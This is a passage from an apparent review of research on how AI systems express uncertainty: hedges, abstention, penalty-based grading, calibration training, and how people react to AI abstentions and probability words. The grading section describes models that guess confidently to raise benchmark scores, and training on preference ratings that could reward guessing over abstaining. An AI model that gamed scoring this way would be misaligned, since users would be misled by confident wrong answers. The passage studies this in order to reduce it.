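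In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 almost never used a general hedge, but they sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of placing a piece. With images of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 asked more often on turns where the original AI player had chosen wrongly (22%) than on turns where it had chosen correctly (11%). This difference mostly disappeared when a written description replaced the images.

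Poelitz and colleagues also found a kind of error that hedges based on the models' uncertainty could not flag well. Vaguer instructions raised both errors and the models' uncertainty. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely raised the uncertainty. The models tended to shift their confidence to one look-alike when they should have spread it over several, so they were almost as confident in the wrong piece as they had been in the right one.

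The form in which a model expresses doubt can matter too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on short stories in which an object was in one of three boxes. If the story ruled out only one box, the model should have been unsure which of the other two held the object. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it answered in words such as "is" or "might", in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

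The researchers then strengthened 20 internal features they had linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers when the model expressed its confidence in words and 30 of 82 where the model should have abstained, but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. The three prompts differed in more than the form of the answer, and the model ran without step-by-step reasoning. The three forms may rank in a different order in larger models.

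### An experiment with well-placed and badly placed hedges

Poelitz and colleagues tested how targeting affects people. In their puzzle, a person sees the target pattern and tells the AI which of 24 pieces to place, but only the AI sees the pieces. The researchers showed 210 UK adults recorded exchanges between a person and GPT-4.1, in which only 36% of the AI's moves were right. For each move, participants rated how likely it was to be right and how confident the AI sounded, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction.

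Each participant saw one of five versions of the same exchanges:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges that the researchers put on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
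| The original message, with the AI's board visible | 65% | 30% |

The original messages often just repeated the person's instruction, and participants accepted right and wrong moves at the same rate. When the messages described the piece, participants could compare it with the one they wanted. They then accepted wrong moves 21 percentage points less often, without accepting fewer right ones, although the AI sounded as confident as before.

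The researchers knew which moves were wrong, so they could hedge only those, and they hedged about half of them. Participants accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge, compared with 59% when they saw the description alone. They accepted 74% of right moves when hedges were in use and 79% with the description alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who saw the hedges separated right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board.

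A real system would have to hedge without being told which moves were wrong. For the self-hedged version, the researchers had GPT-4.1 estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added the same hedge whenever the probability was spread widely enough over several pieces. They set the cutoff so that hedges would be about as common as errors in the full set of recordings. In the experiment, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were targeted little better than chance.

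Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% on the right moves with a misplaced hedge. It also dropped on the wrong moves with a hedge, from 57% to 41%, but rose from 56% to 62% on the wrong moves without one, perhaps because participants took the missing hedge as a good sign.

However, self-hedging did not differ significantly from the description alone on any measure of what participants accepted or how well they told right moves from wrong ones. This includes the 16-point drop in acceptance of hedged wrong moves (*p* = 0.22), the 18-point drop for right moves overall (*p* = 0.09), and the narrower gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves (*p* = 0.14). The researchers did not test the drop from 87% to 49% separately. Self-hedging did make the AI sound much less confident, and participants were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than they were with perfectly placed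 hedges. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that self-hedging can do more harm than good. The differences are in that direction, but the study does not firmly establish that badly placed hedges are worse than none, only that they are worse than well-placed ones.

Misplaced hedges also do more harm when the AI is right more often. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would respond correctly to about 56 of 100 moves with the description alone and 54 with self-hedging. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people responded in the same way, the figures would be 71 and 58. Even the perfectly placed hedges would then add almost nothing to the description, because there would be fewer errors to catch and the slight loss on right moves would apply to more moves.

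Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the exchange. In a live conversation, someone who doubted a correct move could ask about it and then accept it, so a misplaced hedge would do less harm.

### Grading that makes guessing unprofitable

Models may guess without showing doubt partly because of how developers grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly every question, though its error rate was above 75%. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often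 abstained.

They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score is positive only when *p* is above the threshold *t*, so the model should answer only then. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The ringworm answer, with its 60% chance of being right, has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at the 50% threshold. At 75% its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. This scoring rule reverses Chow's by starting from the threshold and calculating the penalty.

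Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess freely in an exam and hold back when errors would do harm. They tested this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, comparing each model's ordinary answers with a cautious method in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the cautious method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who wanted a high score would not adopt it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also improved the other three models' scores.

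OpenAI's published rules for its models, as Kalai and colleagues summarise them, rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The rules do not set a penalty for wrong answers. Any positive penalty fits the ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

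The proposed grading rule does not cover hedges either. It sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained, so "I would guess ringworm" scores the same as "This is ringworm". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting evaluations to account for such wording.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

All four models in that test abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero when it answered in the ordinary way, so it would have done better by never answering. Wang and colleagues had found that abstention barely changed as the announced penalty rose.

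*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a high abstention rate can be misleading. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, these versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

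A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. The models in Moon's study did this on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model.

Better confidence estimates alone might not solve this. In another test, Moon's prompt included the probability that the model's answer was right, and the small models' decisions to answer or abstain still barely depended on the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded more to the stated probability, but they abstained on ordinary questions only about 3 percentage points more often at the 90% threshold than at the 50% threshold.

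A program outside the model can apply the threshold. Moon recalibrated the probability each model gave that its answer was correct, and showed only the answers above the threshold. This let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method clearly outscored the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon calibrated the method on one set of trivia questions and used it on a harder set, it did worse than the instruction at 75%.

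### Training models to express their confidence

Developers can also use the penalty to train a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An earlier method used the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty with a different threshold in each prompt, but the threshold had no effect on the trained model's answers. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the failure to a routine step in the arithmetic.

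The usual training method subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four attempts are right and two are wrong. At a threshold of 50% the scores are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjusted scores are 1 and −1. At 90% the scores are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the adjusted scores are again 1 and −1. Because the adjustment removes the larger penalty, training on these attempts doesn't teach the model to behave differently at the two thresholds. The penalty's size affects the adjusted scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

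He and colleagues left out the division, and gradually scaled down the scores at high thresholds so that large penalties would not dominate training. As the accuracy threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which their version of Qwen3-4B abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, on average over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested at the top setting.

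Moon's training experiment suggests that such behaviour can be fragile. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained with thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%.

Training to a threshold teaches a model when to answer. To teach it to state how confident it is, developers can use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports their true probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives one from the threshold penalty. Multiply all the scores by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. A model that states a confidence of *c* should answer at every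 threshold below *c*. Adding up its scores over all those thresholds gives *c* − *c*²/2 for a right answer and −*c*²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling both gives

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with 90% confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

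If an answer's true probability of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which also rewards both correctness and calibration, raises the worry that a model might give answers it is sure are wrong, because its stated confidence could then be perfectly accurate. A model would gain nothing by doing this under the reward above, since the expected reward would be 0, compared with 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

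The same reward also favours discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A model that is 60% sure of every answer gets an average reward of 0.36. A model that is 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest is right equally often, but its average reward is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45.

Other training methods differ in how they treat errors and abstentions. *CalibraRL* (2026) deducts at least one point for a wrong answer, however low the model's confidence, and bases the reward for abstaining on how many of the model's other attempts at the question were right. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats stated confidence as a bet on the answer, so the model gains or loses more when its confidence is higher.

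Developers can also train a model to use wording that matches its confidence. They measure its confidence on a set of training questions, for instance by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and add a phrase to each answer that expresses that level of confidence. They then fine-tune the model on these examples. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method of this general kind by Eikema and colleagues, improved the match between hedges and confidence.

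Moon similarly trained models to state a numerical confidence, taken from a recalibrated internal signal. On OLMo 3 7B, two of three training runs produced a model that stated 29% for nearly every answer. This reduced its overconfidence but made the number almost useless for finding errors. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values. Applying a 75% threshold to those values scored better than always abstaining.

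## What people do when the AI abstains

In selective prediction, an AI shows some of its predictions and withholds the rest. Researchers usually evaluate this by simulation. They collect answers from the AI and from people working alone on the same cases, then count the AI's answer on cases where it was confident and the person's answer on the rest. If the AI was right on 72 of the 80 cases it answered, and people working alone were right on 12 of the other 20, the simulated team scores 84 out of 100.

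Those 12 right answers come from people who had no AI. The simulation therefore assumes that people who learn the AI has abstained will decide as they would have without one. But an abstention might change how hard they try, and they might treat it as a clue to the answer.

### An early test with wildlife photos

Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with wildlife photos that an AI was unsure about. Each person judged 80 photos, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers chose the photos so that the AI's prediction was right on exactly half.

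| Message with the photo | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 57% |
| "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" (or the reverse) | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the study reports.)

People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had abstained and did not see its prediction. They did 3.5 percentage points better than with no message, a statistically significant gain, so the assumption failed, though in a helpful direction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that a photo was hard and looked more closely, but they did not measure effort. Seeing no message also isn't quite the same as working alone, because everyone knew that an AI was involved and saw its messages on other photos. Some may have paid less attention to the photos without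 one.

The combined message is close to a hedged answer, because it gives the AI's best guess along with a sign that the AI is unsure. On photos the AI got wrong, people were right 41.9% of the time when they saw only the prediction and 50.6% of the time across the other three conditions, which include the combined message. The warning therefore seems to have removed much of the harm from wrong predictions, but people did better when they saw only that the AI had abstained.

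This result may reflect the quality of the predictions more than the effect of hedging. The predictions were right half the time, no better than a coin toss, so they could do little to help people who were right 58% of the time without them. Bare predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photos where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. At those rates, they would have helped overall only if the AI had been right on more than 63% of the photos. A hedged answer with a 70% chance of being right might well be more useful than abstention, but no later experiment appears to have compared the two on the same items.

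### Why wrong suggestions can do more harm than right ones do good

Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference between 5.1 and 8.7 points to how often people already agreed with the AI. When the AI was right, most people would have given the same answer without it, so it could do little to improve their accuracy, but more of them could be misled when it was wrong. Seeing the prediction also raised people's agreement with the AI by 11.6 points when they had little confidence in their own judgment, compared with 4.5 points when they had more.

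Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found a larger imbalance. They asked 108 people whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". On these, accuracy was 76% in the group that always saw the right suggestion, 42% in the group that always saw the wrong one, and 69% in the group that saw the system abstain.

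Wrong suggestions therefore lowered people's accuracy by 27 points compared with abstention, while right ones raised it by 7, a gain that was not statistically significant. If people responded the same way to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, suggestions would improve on abstention only when more than 79% of them were right. If people always followed the suggestions, the cutoff would be 69%, their accuracy when the system abstained. The 79% is rough, because each group saw only one kind of suggestion on the ambiguous phrases, but it shows that the best cutoff depends on how people react to advice as well as on how accurate they are.

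People were also poor judges of their own reactions. In the group that saw wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not influenced them.

The study had no group that worked without the system, so it can't show whether abstention changed how people decided. To test the assumption behind the simulations, researchers need to compare how people decide when the AI abstains with how they decide without AI.

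### Clinicians and missed treatments

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each has its own standard treatment (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, respectively). Clinicians therefore made three decisions for each patient, and the AI gave three scores, from 0 ("unlikely") to 100 ("likely").

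The researchers built 45 cases from real hospital records, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's chart to establish the causes. Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI and the other six with AI scores. Three of those six cases included at least one misleading score. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones.

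The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the system's abstentions were nearly perfect. They also withheld a few correct scores, about 11% of those withheld, because a real system would sometimes do that. Clinicians who would see the message had to pass a check on its meaning beforehand. The correct answer was that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that the clinicians should make their own assessment.

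The table covers only the decisions on which the AI's score was misleading or withheld.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Right diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
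| False diagnoses, among patients without the condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Misleading scores significantly reduced the accuracy of treatment decisions, from 62% to 50%. Withholding them raised it to 55%. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the pattern of errors had changed. Clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they had without AI, but they missed 42% of needed treatments, a significant increase from 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this condition a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

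The results for diagnosis, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, are more reassuring. Diagnostic accuracy was 62% with scores withheld and 63% without AI. Clinicians missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones when scores were withheld, but neither change was significant. The treatment and diagnosis results both suggest that abstention made clinicians less inclined to conclude that a patient had the condition, though only the rise in missed treatments is statistically significant.

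The no-AI cases always came first, so fatigue or haste could explain part of the rise. But on decisions where the AI's score was mostly right and stayed visible, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the abstention group.

An evaluation of the whole system also needs to count these decisions. The researchers withheld 28 of the 135 scores. If we weight the results by those numbers, clinicians made the right treatment decision about 73% of the time without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the misleading scores withheld. A simulation would have assumed that clinicians did as well on the withheld cases as they did without AI (62%), and so predicted 79%. Withholding scores still led to the most correct decisions, but the gain was smaller than a simulation would have suggested, and clinicians missed more treatments than expected in the withheld cases. A real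 system would also be worse than the researchers at choosing which scores to withhold.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check. Or they may have focused on the conditions that still had scores. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think of heart failure first and give too little thought to pneumonia, which psychologists call *availability bias*. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The second would apply only when an AI gives some answers about a case and withholds others. That may be one reason the results differ from those for the wildlife photos, where the AI had only one prediction to withhold.

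Experience with decision support tools may also matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced group was older, with larger shares of men and physicians. But length of training doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the rise was about the same for physicians (11 points) as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

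The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no real patients at risk. Jabbour and colleagues think better training might reduce the missed treatments by making it clear that a condition without a score still needs to be considered. A more explicit message, such as "Pneumonia has not been ruled out", would be harder to mistake for a negative result than "the model defers to you", but the study tested only one wording.

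### What an abstention suggests about the other answers

An abstention can also affect how people see the answers the AI does give. If a chatbot sometimes admits that it can't answer, people might reasonably conclude that it is more careful and that its other answers are more likely to be right.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people gave a chatbot's answers about the same accuracy ratings however often it abstained on other questions. The researchers showed 599 participants the chatbot's responses to 18 general questions. The chatbot answered everything for some participants and abstained two or four times for others. (They call these abstentions "refusals", but the reasons given in them were missing or conflicting information.)

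Participants in this experiment were right not to conclude that the chatbot's abstentions made its other answers more reliable. The researchers replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with abstentions, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A chatbot that abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong would deserve more confidence in its other answers. Testing whether people would notice this over time would require such a chatbot.

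The participants disliked the abstentions and were more satisfied with false answers, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Satisfaction with an unexplained abstention averaged 1.2 on a five-point scale. When the chatbot gave a brief reason, such as having found conflicting information, the average rose to 1.9 among people who saw two abstentions. Among those who saw four, the rise to 1.4 was not significant.

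Nahar and colleagues point out that this could affect training, since developers use people's preferences between answers to decide which behaviour to reward. A model trained on such ratings could learn to guess rather than abstain. However, ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly between the groups, and in the laptop and jacket experiment, Papenmeier and colleagues found no difference in how competent or trustworthy people thought the system was. Developers who looked only at reactions to single answers could therefore overestimate how much abstention damages a product's reputation.

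### Later advice and self-rated expertise

People may dislike an abstention and still take the AI's advice the next time it gives any. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). Their 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest retirement savings or which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were sound. Participants made a choice, read the AI's message, and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they had been right.

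One group read that the AI would advise on every decision. The other read that it would advise only when its advice would be highly valuable to them, and they saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers picked those two at random, so the abstentions did not depend on how good the advice would have been. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, always recommending a sound option that differed from the person's first choice. The researchers counted how often people switched to it.

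| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The "experts" were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on them than on the others (*p* = 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as initial confidence). The fall among the others was not significant on its own, so the study doesn't establish that abstention makes less confident people ignore later advice.

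Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first choice was wrong. Before the first abstention, or the corresponding point in the other group, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates, 61% and 57%. Afterwards, those whose AI had abstained accepted it 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose AI always advised. This later difference was significant, but the whole analysis included only 182 decisions.

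People's reactions to abstention apparently depended on how expert they felt. Their actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict how they reacted. With lower cutoffs for expertise, which counted more people as experts, the difference between experts and others was smaller and no longer significant.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires confident people because they have to keep weighing it against their own opinion. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale) than when it always gave advice (2.6), while non-experts reported 2.8 in both groups. But the researchers estimated that the lower effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference. They also measured effort after the decisions, so the ratings might reflect how people had responded to the advice.

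Another possible cause is that the AI that always gave advice disagreed with people more often. In the two cases where the other AI abstained, it recommended one of the sound options even if the participant had already chosen the other. On average, it contradicted people about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once for the AI that sometimes abstained. The researchers found no evidence that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later. However, only 55 experts were in the group that always got advice, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

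The higher acceptance in this study doesn't show that people relied on the AI appropriately, because all the advice was sound. Someone who followed it blindly would have made a sound choice every time. When a person's first choice was already sound, switching made no difference to accuracy. An AI that abstained might make experts more willing to take good advice, bad advice or both, but the experiment could detect only the effect on good advice.

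The experiment did show that people made worse decisions when the AI withheld good advice. Over the third to sixth decisions, people who did not rate themselves as experts ended with a sound choice 84% of the time if the AI sometimes abstained and 93% if it always advised. For self-rated experts, the figures were 82% and 85%. The loss would be smaller if the AI withheld only its doubtful advice. The instructions may have added to the loss, because someone who believed that the AI spoke only when it had something valuable to add could take "No advice available" as approval of their first choice.

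### When the AI always answers

An AI that always gives an answer may make people less likely to admit when they don't know one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any of them blank or say "I don't know".

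The researchers chose these details because online text rarely mentions them, which makes a language model likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly but also failed on the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice, but provide little evidence of how often a current chatbot would give it.

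In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI for advice. In a repeat that used prepared AI answers to rule out technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

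| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, payment rule stated once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no money at stake (new participants) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, reminder at every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
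| Advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder at every question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell by more than half. Some people must have given up a right answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one, because the share would have stayed the same or risen slightly if the AI had only filled in answers for people who had none. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average also rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

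Financial incentives helped somewhat. People asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, in the experiment with reminders), and those with AI gave more right answers. With reminders, those with AI also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this. AI and money seemed to act separately, with AI having a much larger effect.

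Under the payment rule, a person who declined every question would have lost nothing. In the experiment with advice on request and reminders, people without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost 36 cents on average.

Someone who has good reason to think an AI is usually right should answer more questions with its help, so saying "I don't know" less often isn't a mistake in itself. If the advice had been good, following it would have raised participants' accuracy. They had no warning that these questions were unusually hard for the AI, and its answers gave them little reason to suspect it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not include an AI that abstained or hedged, so we don't know whether seeing one do so would have made people more willing to admit their own doubt.

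## How people understand probability words and numbers

A hedged answer contains more information than an abstention, but it helps only if people understand the hedge roughly as intended. Most research on how people interpret hedges concerns human advisers, such as intelligence analysts, climate scientists and weather forecasters, and much of it predates chatbots by decades.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

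In March 1951, US intelligence officials agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other officials who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. One said about 20%, another said 80%, and the rest fell in between.

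Kent drew up a table that tied five phrases to five probabilities, including "probable" for about 75% and "chances about even" for about 50%. Some colleagues liked it, but others laughed at it or objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up trying to get everyone to adopt it. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed the meaning of such phrases and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about the others.

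Official scales for probability words are now common, but they conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%. The US intelligence standard, which Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities*, uses it for 55% to 80%. A 60% chance that a skin patch is ringworm would be "likely" on the US intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale.

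Readers who have never seen a scale differ even more. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but a quarter of participants took it to mean less than 70%. When the sentences contained no numbers, participants' median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", though the latter should mean less than 10%. About 64% of these participants reversed the intended order of the terms at least once.

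The wording of the test may have made some of these results worse. To get enough sentences with negative terms, the researchers rewrote four sentences, which produced double negatives that readers could easily misread, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But people also misread the "very likely" sentences, none of which had double negatives.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

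### Printing the range beside the word

The IPCC's reports define probability words in a table, but readers have to look it up. Budescu's survey compared this with sentences that gave the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The figures below show how often people's estimates fell within the IPCC's range.

| Term and IPCC range | Definitions in a separate table | Range beside the word |
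|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 37% | 43% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 19% | 37% |

The gain was largest for the two extreme terms, but most readings still fell outside the range, even when people could see it. People's prior beliefs about climate change may have influenced their answers. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance counts as both "likely" and "very likely", which could confuse anyone who expects each term to have a separate range.

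Wintle and colleagues avoided the second problem by using the US intelligence scale, whose ranges do not overlap. They showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the writer meant. They then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. If someone thinks it means 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

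The average overlap was 32% with the probability words alone and 66% with the numerical range in brackets. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, and a box that appeared when people moved the mouse over the word raised it to 40%. Fewer than half of the people who had these aids used them even once. Explaining a chatbot's terms on a help page would probably work no better than these aids did.

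These studies are a fairly weak test of understanding, because a participant who sees "(5–20%)" can copy it. When the words came with a range in brackets, 82% of best estimates fell inside it, compared with 59% for the words alone, so almost a fifth of estimates fell outside a range that people had just read. Neither study tested whether the ranges led to better decisions.

Organisations could also redefine the words to match ordinary usage. Budescu reports that ranges derived from American readers' own definitions matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of that gain comes from widening the ranges for the extreme terms, which makes them easier to match but less informative.

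Printing a fixed range beside each probability phrase would solve only part of the problem for a chatbot. Liu and Cohan found that a model can use the same phrase at quite different levels of confidence in different subjects, so the range would sometimes be wrong.

### Phrases that point in opposite directions

Two phrases can suggest the same probability and still lead people to opposite conclusions. "There's a chance it will work" makes people think about success, while "it's doubtful that it will work" makes them think about failure. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, whose research on this property dates back to the 1980s and 1990s, call it *directionality*.

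Researchers test how people understand probability phrases by having them complete sentences. In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) gives an example about oil prices. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…" with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. If the sentence begins "It is not quite certain", they give reasons against a rise, such as new oil fields.

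An early experiment showed that a phrase's direction, meaning whether it points towards an event happening or not happening, is separate from the probability it conveys. One forecaster called it "possible" that oil would reach $20, and another called it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A different group learned that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. The first forecaster seemed to give the event a lower probability but got more credit when it happened, because "possible" pointed towards it.

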